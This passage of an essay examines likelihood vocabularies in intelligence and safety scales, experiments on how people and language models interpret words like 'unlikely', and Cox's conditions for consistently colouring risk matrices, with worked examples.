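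The IPCC's scale dates from a 2010 guidance note. It also has a few optional terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5% and "more likely than not" for above 50%. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, criticises the panel for not updating the framework since 2010. The seventh assessment is still being drafted (IPCC, 2026), so the finished reports may define the words differently.

### Touching, separate or overlapping ranges

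Each US range begins where the previous one ends, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a word. But a small change in the estimate can change the word. For example, a coup is "very unlikely" at 19% and "unlikely" at 21%, although hardly anyone can estimate the chance of a coup that precisely.

The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, such as the one between 20% and 25%, so neighbouring words always describe noticeably different probabilities. An analyst who estimates in steps of five percentage points will still nearly always land inside a range. The exception is 50%. "Realistic possibility" stops just below it and "likely" starts at about 55%, so the yardstick has no word for an even chance. This may be meant to make analysts commit to one side, but an even chance is sometimes the best estimate.

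Several of the IPCC's ranges sit inside one another, so anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely" and "likely". This suits scientists who can show that a probability is at least 66% but can't set an upper limit. But "unlikely" can mean a 30% chance or a one in a million chance unless writers choose the narrowest term that fits.

A likelihood word also needs a stated time period, just as a matrix category does. Kent's sentence about Castro included an end date, and ODNI asks analysts to address the timing of an outcome as well as its likelihood.

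### Synonyms

Using different words for the same likelihood causes confusion, even though variety is good in most prose. If an analyst calls an attack "unlikely" in one paragraph and "improbable" in the next, readers may look for a difference that the analyst didn't intend.

Kent thought a ban on synonyms would restrict writers intolerably, so he accepted a list of them for each level. He treated "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", but the UK yardstick now puts the two terms at different levels. ODNI provides two complete sets of terms, which gives each level one synonym. It strongly encourages analysts to use only one set, and a report that mixes them must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same. The UK allows a synonym at only one level, "likely or probable". NATO lists a single term for each level, which is the easiest rule to follow and to check.

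Kent would have struck out one phrase in the UK yardstick, "realistic possibility". Like "serious possibility", it adds an adjective to a word he wanted left unmodified. The yardstick now gives the phrase an official range, but readers who don't have the yardstick at hand must guess what it means, much as the State Department had to with "serious possibility" in 1951.

### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

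All four organisations describe the strength of the evidence on a separate scale, usually called confidence, because two estimates with the same probability can rest on very different evidence. There is excellent evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an analyst with hardly any sources in a country might also give a coup there a 50% chance. A single new report could change the coup estimate a lot, while one more toss would barely affect the estimate for the coin.

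The UK uses three confidence ratings: high, moderate and low. They are based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An accompanying statement explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from. NATO's draft has the same three levels but bases them mainly on the sources, with "low" for fragmentary or doubtful information. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, explains that the panel's confidence scale combines the amount of evidence with how far experts agree about it.

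Readers easily confuse the confidence and likelihood scales. Someone skimming "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember "high" and forget "unlikely". ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which is a good rule and easy to follow. The IPCC seems to have had more trouble. Janzwood reports criticism that authors applied its terms inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

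For rare events, weak evidence can also change the likelihood itself. Suppose a safety analysis puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Reporting "one in a million, low confidence" leaves the reader to do this calculation. It would be better to give the higher figure as the estimate and use the confidence rating to explain why it is so uncertain.

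### One probability, four different words

An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" under the US directive, a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale, an "even chance" on NATO's scale, and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A British reader of an American report would take "unlikely" to mean a probability of 25% to 35%.

The same word can also stand for quite different probabilities. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) think this problem may be worse when organisations work together. "Unlikely" can mean 44% in an American report and 12% in a NATO one. If a company had a policy of accepting any risk rated "unlikely", whether it tolerated a 40% chance of the harm would depend on the lexicon it used.

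Intelligence and engineering scales clash far more. Under the US intelligence directive, "improbable" means 20% to 45%. In the Department of Defense's example scale for system safety, it means less than one in a million. The lowest probability that an intelligence analyst may call "improbable" is therefore more than 200,000 times any probability the safety scale would give that label. "Remote" means 1% to 5% under the directive and between one in a million and 1 in 1,000 on the safety scale. Both meanings are official within the Department of Defense, because its Defense Intelligence Agency also falls under the intelligence directive.

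Printing the lexicon next to the judgment would tell readers which meaning applies. Putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "unlikely (20 to 45%)", is safer because people copy sentences out of reports without the lexicon.

### Very small probabilities

None of the four scales distinguishes between chances below 1%. The lowest US range starts at 1%, so smaller chances have no defined term. On the other three scales, a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe get the same term, which is "remote chance" in the UK, "highly unlikely" at NATO and "exceptionally unlikely" at the IPCC. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

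The earliest work already had this gap. Kent's lowest phrase above "impossibility" stops at about 2%. The lowest non-zero answer on Wark's form was 10%, so someone who thought a phrase meant 1 in 1,000 had to choose between 10% and zero. These limits were reasonable for their purposes, because a government that learns of a 5% chance of invasion will probably prepare for it, and analysts could rarely have told 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

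Using likelihood words is much less reasonable when they replace a safety limit, because a "remote chance" could be 500 times Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, or far below it.

Reassuring statements have the same weakness. On the US scale, saying it is "almost certain" that a system will not fail leaves a 1% to 5% chance that it will, so 10 to 50 of every 1,000 such systems would fail on average. Few people would call a nuclear power station or an airliner safe with that chance of failure. On the same scale, an AI developer who wrote that a model would "almost certainly not" help someone cause a pandemic would be allowing a 1% to 5% chance that it would.

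Safety engineers use scales that extend to lower probabilities. The Department of Defense and the UN food agency each use separate words for a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance, and the FAA's scale goes lowest, to "extremely improbable". The UK's National Risk Register, by contrast, puts both chances in its bottom band.

In principle, anyone could extend an intelligence lexicon in the same way, by adding a word for each factor of ten. English has plenty of phrases for tiny chances, but they have no fixed order in ordinary usage, and few people could say whether "remote" is smaller than "negligible". Dhami and colleagues add that analysts already interpret terms chosen for probabilities below 10% as meaning much higher probabilities. For tiny chances, it is simpler to write "about 1 in 100,000", with a range if the estimate is rough, than to use a word.

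## How readers interpret likelihood words

The best argument against Kent's table was that defining likelihood words carefully is pointless if readers interpret them loosely. Experiments have largely confirmed this, showing that people disagree widely about what the words mean and that official definitions help only a little unless the numbers appear right next to the words.

### How far readers differ over one word

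Even for a single person, a likelihood word covers a range of probabilities. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) described this range with a "membership function", a curve that gives every probability a value from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it definitely fits). For "likely", someone might give 75% a value of 1, 60% a value of 0.5 and 30% a value of 0. The researchers built the curves from two experiments in which people compared pairs of probabilities. Later work has found broad curves for most likelihood words. The sharp limits in a lexicon don't reflect this gradual change in how well a word fits.

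Readers also differ from each other. For *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed eight sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers meant. Among the 236 participants who saw no numbers, 59% of the best estimates fell inside the official US range for the word, and people's own ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average.

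The overlap is the width that two ranges share, divided by the total width they cover. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. This measure is a bit strict, because a reader whose range lies entirely inside the official one but is half as wide scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without this penalty. Agreement rose, but the differences between the ways of presenting the words remained.

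Readers disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely". Across all versions of the experiment, the average best estimate for "unlikely" was 29%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, so answers of 10% and 50% were both ordinary. For "likely", the standard deviation was only 13 points. This is a problem for safety work, where the hazards that people accept are mostly those described as "unlikely".

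According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews found that individuals use likelihood words consistently but differ substantially from one another, though other studies dispute that individuals are consistent. If the reviews are right, a manager who rates every hazard alone may produce a fairly coherent list, but other people who read it may take the same words to mean different likelihoods.

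### What an official lexicon changes

A lexicon should reduce these differences, since readers no longer have to rely on their own sense of a word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Everyone read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities that its authors intended. One group saw only the words. A second group saw the IPCC's lexicon and could reopen it at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numeric range next to each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

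Access to the lexicon made little difference. For the four main terms, 14% of the ranges given by participants with the lexicon lay wholly inside the official ranges, compared with 6% for those who saw only the words. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, yet a quarter of the participants put it below 70%.

People misread the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader put both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at 33%, although the IPCC uses them to mean at most 33% and at most 10%, respectively.

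The researchers reworded four sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, which produced confusing double negatives such as "unlikely" followed by "will not". A reader who misread one of these might have given the probability of the opposite event. This probably doesn't explain much, though, since the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

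Printing the range next to the word helped more. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, and it lowered the median estimate for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, still well above the 10% limit that most of these readers had just seen in the sentence.

In a larger version of the experiment, in 24 countries and 17 languages, readers' estimates again shifted towards 50%, and printed ranges again helped. Wintle and colleagues report that 27% of best estimates in that experiment fell inside the official range when readers had a link to the lexicon, and 40% did when the range was in the sentence. Participants clicked on the link only about one time in eight.

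### Printing the range next to the word

Wintle and colleagues compared more ways of presenting the numbers, using the US lexicon, whose ranges, unlike the IPCC's, don't overlap. One group saw only words, one could click on a link to the full lexicon, one could hover over the word to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
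|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the lexicon | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people with a link or a pop-up ever used it, which explains only part of the difference. Among those who did, the overlap was still only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up, partly because they didn't look up every word. Most organisations define their terms in an appendix or on a separate page, which is roughly equivalent to the link.

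Readers who saw the range in brackets could have scored 100% by copying it, so an overlap of 66% is lower than it looks. Some presumably gave a range narrower than the printed one, which lowered their score. Others must have relied on their own interpretation of the word, since 18% of the best estimates were still outside the range.

Mandel and Irwin also describe an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment that gave the probability in NATO's words, in numeric ranges or in both. Although participants had seen NATO's scale shortly before, the median estimates among those who got only the word were about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Just over a tenth of this group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates, as if the word had conveyed no number to them. Without the people who answered 50%, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges,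 so the average reader was perhaps less confused than the full group's medians suggest.

Some people in the words-only group had seen NATO's scale as an ordered list of terms without numbers, which is how many risk matrices present their likelihood rows. Including the numbers in the scale raised the overlap only from 33% to 40% and did not significantly improve best estimates. Putting numbers in the assessment itself made much more difference, and numeric ranges alone worked as well as ranges combined with words.

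### Intelligence analysts

Even professional intelligence analysts interpret some likelihood phrases differently from official lexicons. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases. On average, the best fit for "remote chance" was 23%, slightly higher than the 19% for "very unlikely". The US lexicon reserves "remote" for chances of 1% to 5%. In a similar task, 27 British analysts put "remote chance" at about 17%, and for most phrases their answers fitted the US lexicon better than the British lexicon then in use.

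The samples were small, and the analysts disagreed widely. The standard deviation for "remote chance" was 31 points in both countries, so some analysts must have matched the phrase to a very high probability. The averages are therefore rough, but they are no evidence that analysts naturally read "remote" as a few per cent.

Ho and colleagues then built a new lexicon from the Canadian answers. They averaged the membership functions for each phrase and set the limit between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed. When they tested it on the British analysts, 79% of judgments fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American lexicon and 56% for the British one. A similar exercise with IPCC terms raised the share from about a quarter to between 41% and 50%, depending on the method and the country.

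Part of this improvement comes from wider ranges at the ends of the scale. In the climate version, "very likely" covers 75 to 100% instead of 90 to 100%, so more answers count as correct, but the phrase is less informative. For rare hazards, this loss outweighs the improvement, because a lexicon that follows ordinary usage has no word that people reliably read as below 1%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the extremes for this reason.

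Dhami and colleagues tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who read the likelihood words in a foreign language. Participants saw a chart linking twelve people to an insurgent group and estimated the probability that each person was a member. One version of the chart labelled each link with a likelihood word. The other two had no labels and varied the links' darkness or thickness instead, without explaining what this meant. Participants were more sensitive to the intended probability with words than with thickness, but not more than with darkness. They disagreed with each other about as much with words as with unexplained darkness or thickness.

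Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to the likelihood words in its reports between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because readers might think the figures came from a scientific calculation. Barnes, who ran the trial, reports that they grew accustomed to the practice and gave more attention to their probability judgments. This is one unit's experience, described by someone who promoted the practice, but it suggests that analysts can get used to numbers.

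### The severity effect

The event being described also affects how people interpret a likelihood word. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* reports an earlier finding that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe than when it is more neutral. For example, people would read "a small chance" of death as more likely than "a small chance" of a headache.

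The direction of this effect may not be the same everywhere. Budescu and colleagues cite work by Patt and Schrag, who also found that people interpret likelihood words differently depending on the severity of the event, but suspected that the public would underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. This might happen because readers expect writers to exaggerate serious dangers and discount the words accordingly.

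Readers of a risk matrix count severity twice if they take the same likelihood word to mean a higher probability when the harm is worse. The two axes are meant to be independent, with likelihood in the rows and severity in the columns. Suppose two hazards are in the "unlikely" row, and a manager reads the word as 5% for a sprained ankle and 10% for a death. If the company considers a death 1,000 times as bad as a sprain, the manager will treat the fatal hazard as having 2,000 times the expected harm, even though the two probabilities could be equal.

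An assessor can also pick a stronger likelihood word for a worse outcome, which in the warehouse matrix could raise a fatal hazard from Medium to High. A reader who then adjusts the likelihood further upward adds to the error.

Because the safety budget is limited, a hidden margin for severe hazards can take money away from smaller, more frequent ones that cause more harm in total, though some people may welcome the extra caution about deaths. A company that wants this caution can require a lower probability in the column for deaths and write the requirement down, so that others can see how much extra caution it has chosen.

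### Base rates

People also tend to assign a higher probability to a likelihood word when they think the event is common. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* lists this perceived base rate as a partial explanation for why people read the same expression differently in different contexts. For example, readers would tend to take "a good chance of rain" to mean a higher probability in Manchester in November than in Cairo in July, even if both forecasters had the same probability in mind.

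Severe accidents are usually rarer than mild ones, so the base-rate effect can counteract the severity effect. It's hard to predict which will be larger in a given report. The two effects are also difficult to separate in an experiment, because changing an outcome's severity often changes how common people think it is.

Base rates are a particular problem for new technologies, which have no long accident record for readers to agree on. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe absurd and someone who expects one within ten years could read the same "unlikely" and each think it confirms their own view. With a number, they could at least see that they disagree with the author.

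### Positive and negative phrasing

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" of it being effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned the two phrases the same numeric probability.

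The usual explanation is that a positive phrase draws attention to reasons why something might happen, and a negative phrase to reasons why it might not. This makes the phrase an implicit recommendation as well as an estimate. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that likelihood words convey the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers do the opposite.

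An engineer who writes that there is "some possibility" of a seal failing encourages readers to replace it, whereas "it is doubtful that the seal will fail" encourages them to leave it alone. Both phrases could describe a 20% chance, so the engineer can influence the decision without changing the estimate, perhaps without noticing. Most official terms for low probabilities, including "unlikely" and "improbable", are negative and draw attention to the accident not happening. That may be the wrong emphasis for a hazard with a 5% chance of killing someone.

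This effect seems to influence decisions more than numerical estimates. The experiment with NATO's scale also varied whether the assessment described civilians surviving or dying, and this made no significant difference to the probabilities people inferred.

### The case for words

People who write assessments mostly prefer words, which feel more natural to them, while people who receive assessments tend to prefer numbers. But writers don't always prefer words. In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants used words more often for uncertainty that came from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers more often for uncertainty about how often something happens. This difference shrank greatly when the researchers held the precision of the uncertainty constant. So people seem to use words largely because their estimates are vague, and a numeric range can also convey that vagueness.

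A bare number leaves out some of what a likelihood word can convey. A doctor who says "there's a good chance this will work" is giving advice and encouragement along with an estimate, and many patients want both. But a committee that has to accept or reject a risk can argue with a recommendation much more easily if the author states it in a separate sentence than if the author hints at it through the choice of adjective.

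Authors may also worry about how they will look if they are wrong, but neither numbers nor words reliably protect a reputation. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, numbers made them more credible than words if the event happened, and words made them more credible if it did not. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

People do misread numbers. Ho and colleagues point out that "10%" can mean exactly 10%, about 10%, at least 10% or at most 10%. Wintle and colleagues found that people with better numeracy matched the official ranges more closely when interpreting likelihood words, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25. This gives no reason to think that words help readers who struggle with numbers.

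A numeric range next to a likelihood word can also be ambiguous. In "likely (55–80%)", the range might be the official definition of "likely" or the analyst's own estimate for this event. Mandel and Irwin propose dropping the word, so that the range can only be the analyst's estimate. In his advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) preferred to keep both but let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65–75%)".

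Readers notice how wide a stated range is. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the IPCC's full range for "very likely" gave ranges 23 points wide, while those who saw a narrower one gave ranges 11 points wide. Adding numbers to the word, or using numbers alone as Mandel and Irwin propose, is much better than using a word alone. Numbers alone are simpler, and there is little reason to insist on the word, since it adds nothing measurable to readers' understanding of the probability.

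### How language models read and write these words

Language models now draft and summarise risk documents, so a likelihood word may pass through a model before it reaches a person. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the probabilities that 19 models gave for eleven likelihood expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. Each model was asked about each expression ten times. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were no longer the newest by the end of 2026.

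On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly identical values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they tended to give higher probabilities for the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. Estimates for "possible" also varied most from model to model, as they do from person to person, which further supports Kent's decision to keep the word off his scale.

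The upward shift could mislead readers. If a model uses "unlikely" for a somewhat higher probability than its readers do, "a fault is unlikely" will reassure them more than it should. The shift may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference averaged only about two percentage points, and Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The argument that the shift could mislead readers also has a gap, because the models interpreted isolated words, and a model that writes "unlikely" in a report may never have estimated a probability.

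In a second test, which more closely resembled writing, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe that probability, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
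| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because nobody has a different word for every percentage. The larger models were still fairly consistent with themselves, but four of the smaller ones did worse than they would have by always answering 50. The test used whole percentages, so it did not measure how models would describe chances of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, where safety limits usually lie.

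Asking a model to explain its answer generally made it more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. It also produced some odd failures, such as when GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the question.

Models also show a version of the base-rate effect. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave a likelihood expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true, and the effect was much stronger than in people. If newer models still do this, a model summarising someone else's risk assessment could change the assessment's meaning to fit its own estimate of the risk.

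Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether the likelihood words that language models choose match how often the models are right. They collected the numeric values that people had given 115 expressions in earlier studies, had models answer test questions using such expressions, and checked whether the values separated right answers from wrong ones. The values did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school maths problems. Both models in this comparison, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, are now old.

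Duan and colleagues then fitted separate numeric values for each model's likelihood words, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were correct. The meaning of "likely" therefore depends on how often the model is right when it uses the word. This approach is appealing because anyone can check the definitions against results. But it requires many questions with known answers, and there is no large set of AI catastrophes that could be used to test the word "improbable".

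The opposite approach is to make models use the words as people do. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases using the average probability people assign to each, taken from an analysis of 35 common expressions. This should remove a systematic difference between models and people, but not the disagreement among people. If half of a report's readers take "unlikely" to mean less than 20% and the other half take it to mean more, a model that uses it for exactly 20% will still mislead many of them, so it would do better to give the number.

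## Deciding which cells are acceptable

Once the categories have limits and names, somebody has to decide which combinations of severity and likelihood to accept, and that decision applies to every hazard later placed in those cells. Most matrices show the decision with colours. In the oil industry's usual scheme of green, yellow and red, the edge of the red area is the acceptance boundary.

JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined oil industry papers and found that most coloured their risk matrices inconsistently. For example, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out the conditions for a consistent colouring, which very few colourings meet.

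### Cox's three conditions

Cox tests a matrix against expected harm, measuring the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its severity. Both run from 0 to 1, and a severity of 1 is the worst harm on the scale. Severity increases from left to right and probability from bottom to top. Green is the lowest rating, red is the highest, and any other colour is intermediate.

Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. This is about the weakest requirement one could set for a matrix, and it doesn't restrict the yellow cells.

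Betweenness means that a small increase in probability and severity can't move a hazard directly from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one has to pass through an intermediate cell.

Under consistent colouring, risks of equal size should ideally get the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for the extreme colours, red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells. The reverse rule applies to green. A cell may have an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if it contains some risks larger than those in a red cell and others smaller than those in a green cell.

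### Why red and green cells can't touch

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains Cox's paper, derives most of the results from the shape of the equal-risk curve. For an expected harm of n, the curve is:

probability = n / severity

If n is 0.3, the curve passes through the point where severity is 0.5 and probability is 0.6, and the point where severity is 0.6 and probability is 0.5. It always slopes downwards, whereas the cell edges are horizontal or vertical. Risks above the curve are larger than n, and risks below it are smaller.

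Cox's first lemma is that no red cell in a weakly consistent matrix shares an edge with a green cell. If two such cells did share an edge, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would cut through both cells, because the curve slopes. The green cell would then contain points above the curve and the red cell would contain points below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones, which weak consistency forbids.

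For example, suppose a green cell and a red cell meet at a severity of 0.6, with green on the lower side, and both cover probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. A hazard with a severity of 0.59 and a probability of 0.59 is green, and its risk is about 0.35. A hazard with a severity of 0.61 and a probability of 0.41 is red, but its risk is about 0.25.

The second lemma is that a weakly consistent matrix with a green bottom-left cell has no red cells in the bottom row or the left column. Every cell in the bottom row includes probabilities down to zero, so it contains risks arbitrarily close to zero, however severe the harm. A red cell there would therefore contain risks smaller than some in the green corner cell, which weak consistency rules out. The same argument applies to the left column, where severity goes down to zero.

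The first lemma also rules out matrices with only two colours. Any path through edge-sharing cells from the green corner to the red corner would at some point go directly from green to red. This is a serious problem for a matrix meant to replace a numeric limit, because a limit divides risks into exactly two groups. With only "accept" and "reject" cells, some possible hazards in "accept" cells will always be riskier than some in "reject" cells. Adding yellow cells removes the contradiction, but then somebody has to decide what to do about each yellow hazard.

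### The only permitted colourings

By Cox's theorem, a matrix that meets all three conditions has an entirely green left column and bottom row, and no red in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. The absence of red follows from the first lemma, because a red cell there would touch a green one. The proof that the left column and bottom row are green is longer and uses betweenness and consistent colouring to rule out yellow.

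With three colours, this leaves only one possible 3×3 matrix:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

There is also only one possible 4×4 matrix:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
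| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

If the four bands on each axis are equally wide, the smallest risk in a red cell is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no risk in a green cell is larger than that.

This would still be a strange acceptance rule. The bottom row covers probabilities up to 25%, so a 24% chance of the worst possible harm is green. Cox's conditions only concern how risks are ranked, so a matrix can meet all of them and still lead people to accept far too much risk.

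### Checking published matrices

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a matrix from the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Marginal | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Yellow | Orange | Red | Red |
| Highly likely | Green | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| Likely | Green | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| Unlikely | Green | Green | Yellow | Orange |
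| Almost never | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

This matrix passes the tests in both lemmas, because no red cell touches a green one and there is no red in the left column or the bottom row. It also satisfies betweenness, since red and green cells don't meet even at a corner. But it fails the theorem's test because two of the outer cells, "almost certain" with "negligible" and "almost never" with "catastrophic", are yellow. *Risk Assessment Matrix*, another US Army table, has the same pattern of ratings under different names and fails in the same two cells.

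The failure seems minor. "Almost never" presumably includes probabilities close to zero, so the yellow cell in that row contains some tiny risks that would be green elsewhere. But few people would want a planner to accept, without further review, every catastrophic risk rated "almost never".

Intermediate colours in the bottom row cause more trouble in weather forecasting. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that the matrix used by Britain's Met Office assigns a Yellow Warning to some cells in its lowest likelihood row. Severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so taking the matrix literally would put the country under a permanent warning. In practice, forecasters need some small positive likelihood before they issue one. The same problem could arise in a safety matrix, because every conceivable catastrophe belongs at least in the bottom row. If a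 company had to monitor every risk in a yellow cell there, it would, strictly speaking, have to monitor asteroid strikes. Giving the row a minimum likelihood would fix this.

Taggart and Wilke also found that separate severity categories can produce perverse ratings when one hazard has several possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster issues a warning only if at least one category of rainfall has a probability of 10% or more. The forecaster would warn of an 11% chance of moderate rain with no chance of anything worse, but would not warn if moderate, severe and extreme rain each had a 9% chance. The second forecast is more threatening, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

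They solve this by making the categories overlap, as in "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse". The forecaster rates the likelihood of each and issues the highest warning that results. Safety engineers could do the same for a fire that might injure one person or kill twenty.

### The fuel leak

Rank reversal means giving the higher rating to the risk with the smaller expected harm. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. With 16 ounces to the pound, the small leak adds up to:

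1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds a week

This is more than five times as much fuel as the weekly spill. Under an earlier edition of the Department of Defense's standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But a one-ounce spill is "negligible", which makes the risk Medium, while a ten-pound spill is "marginal" or even "critical", which makes the risk High. A manager who fixed the High risk first would leave the larger source of pollution running.

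The problem arises partly because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same rating as one. It also depends on how the assessor defines the hazard. If the assessor rated a week's leakage instead of a single spill, the small leak would count as a loss of 52.5 pounds and the problem would disappear. Ten pounds of fuel released at once may also do more damage than the same amount released in tiny doses. To justify the ratings, though, each pound released at once would have to be more than five times as harmful, which is possible but not obvious.

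Reversals also happen in matrices that meet all of Cox's conditions. One example uses the permitted 3×3 matrix with equal bands and a worst possible loss of $1 million. Project A has a 35% chance of losing $350,000, and Project B has a 32% chance of losing $950,000.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 35% | $350,000 | $122,500 | Yellow |
| Project B | 32% | $950,000 | $304,000 | Green |

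Project B is green because its probability is just under a third, even though its expected loss is about two and a half times that of Project A. Weak consistency allows this because it only compares red with green.

Pickering (2010) notes in *Risk matrices* that people also use matrices to show that a safety measure has worked. In the same matrix, lowering the probability of the $950,000 loss from 65% to 35% reduces the expected loss by $285,000 but leaves the project yellow. Lowering it from 35% to 32% reduces the expected loss by only $28,500 but turns the project green. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of green projects would choose the second measure. This example supports Cox's conclusion that organisations can't allocate money for safety measures effectively using a matrix's categories.

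### How many pairs a matrix can rank

Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. In a weakly consistent matrix, the colours reliably show which of two hazards is the greater risk only when one is red and the other green. If both are yellow, the colours don't rank them, and if one is yellow and the other green, the ranking may be wrong.

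The exact share depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are distributed. Suppose probability and severity are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. One ninth of hazards are then red in the permitted 3×3 matrix and five ninths are green, so the share of pairs with one of each is:

2 × 1/9 × 5/9 ≈ 12%

For the permitted 4×4 matrix, the same calculation gives about 22%. These figures are somewhat better than Cox's, but most pairs still have no guaranteed order.

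However, an ambiguous pair isn't necessarily ranked wrongly. Under the same assumptions, two hazards in the 3×3 matrix have the same colour about 43% of the time. When their colours differ, the higher-rated hazard has the larger expected harm in about 98% of cases. Reversals are therefore fairly rare, and the main weakness of a well-coloured matrix in this situation is that it produces many ties.

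### When severe hazards are rare

The picture changes if severe hazards tend to be unlikely and mild ones tend to be likely. Cox shows this with a 2×2 matrix, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain. A hazard is High if its frequency and severity are both high, Low if both are low and Medium otherwise. Cox then assumes that frequency falls as severity rises:

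frequency = z − severity
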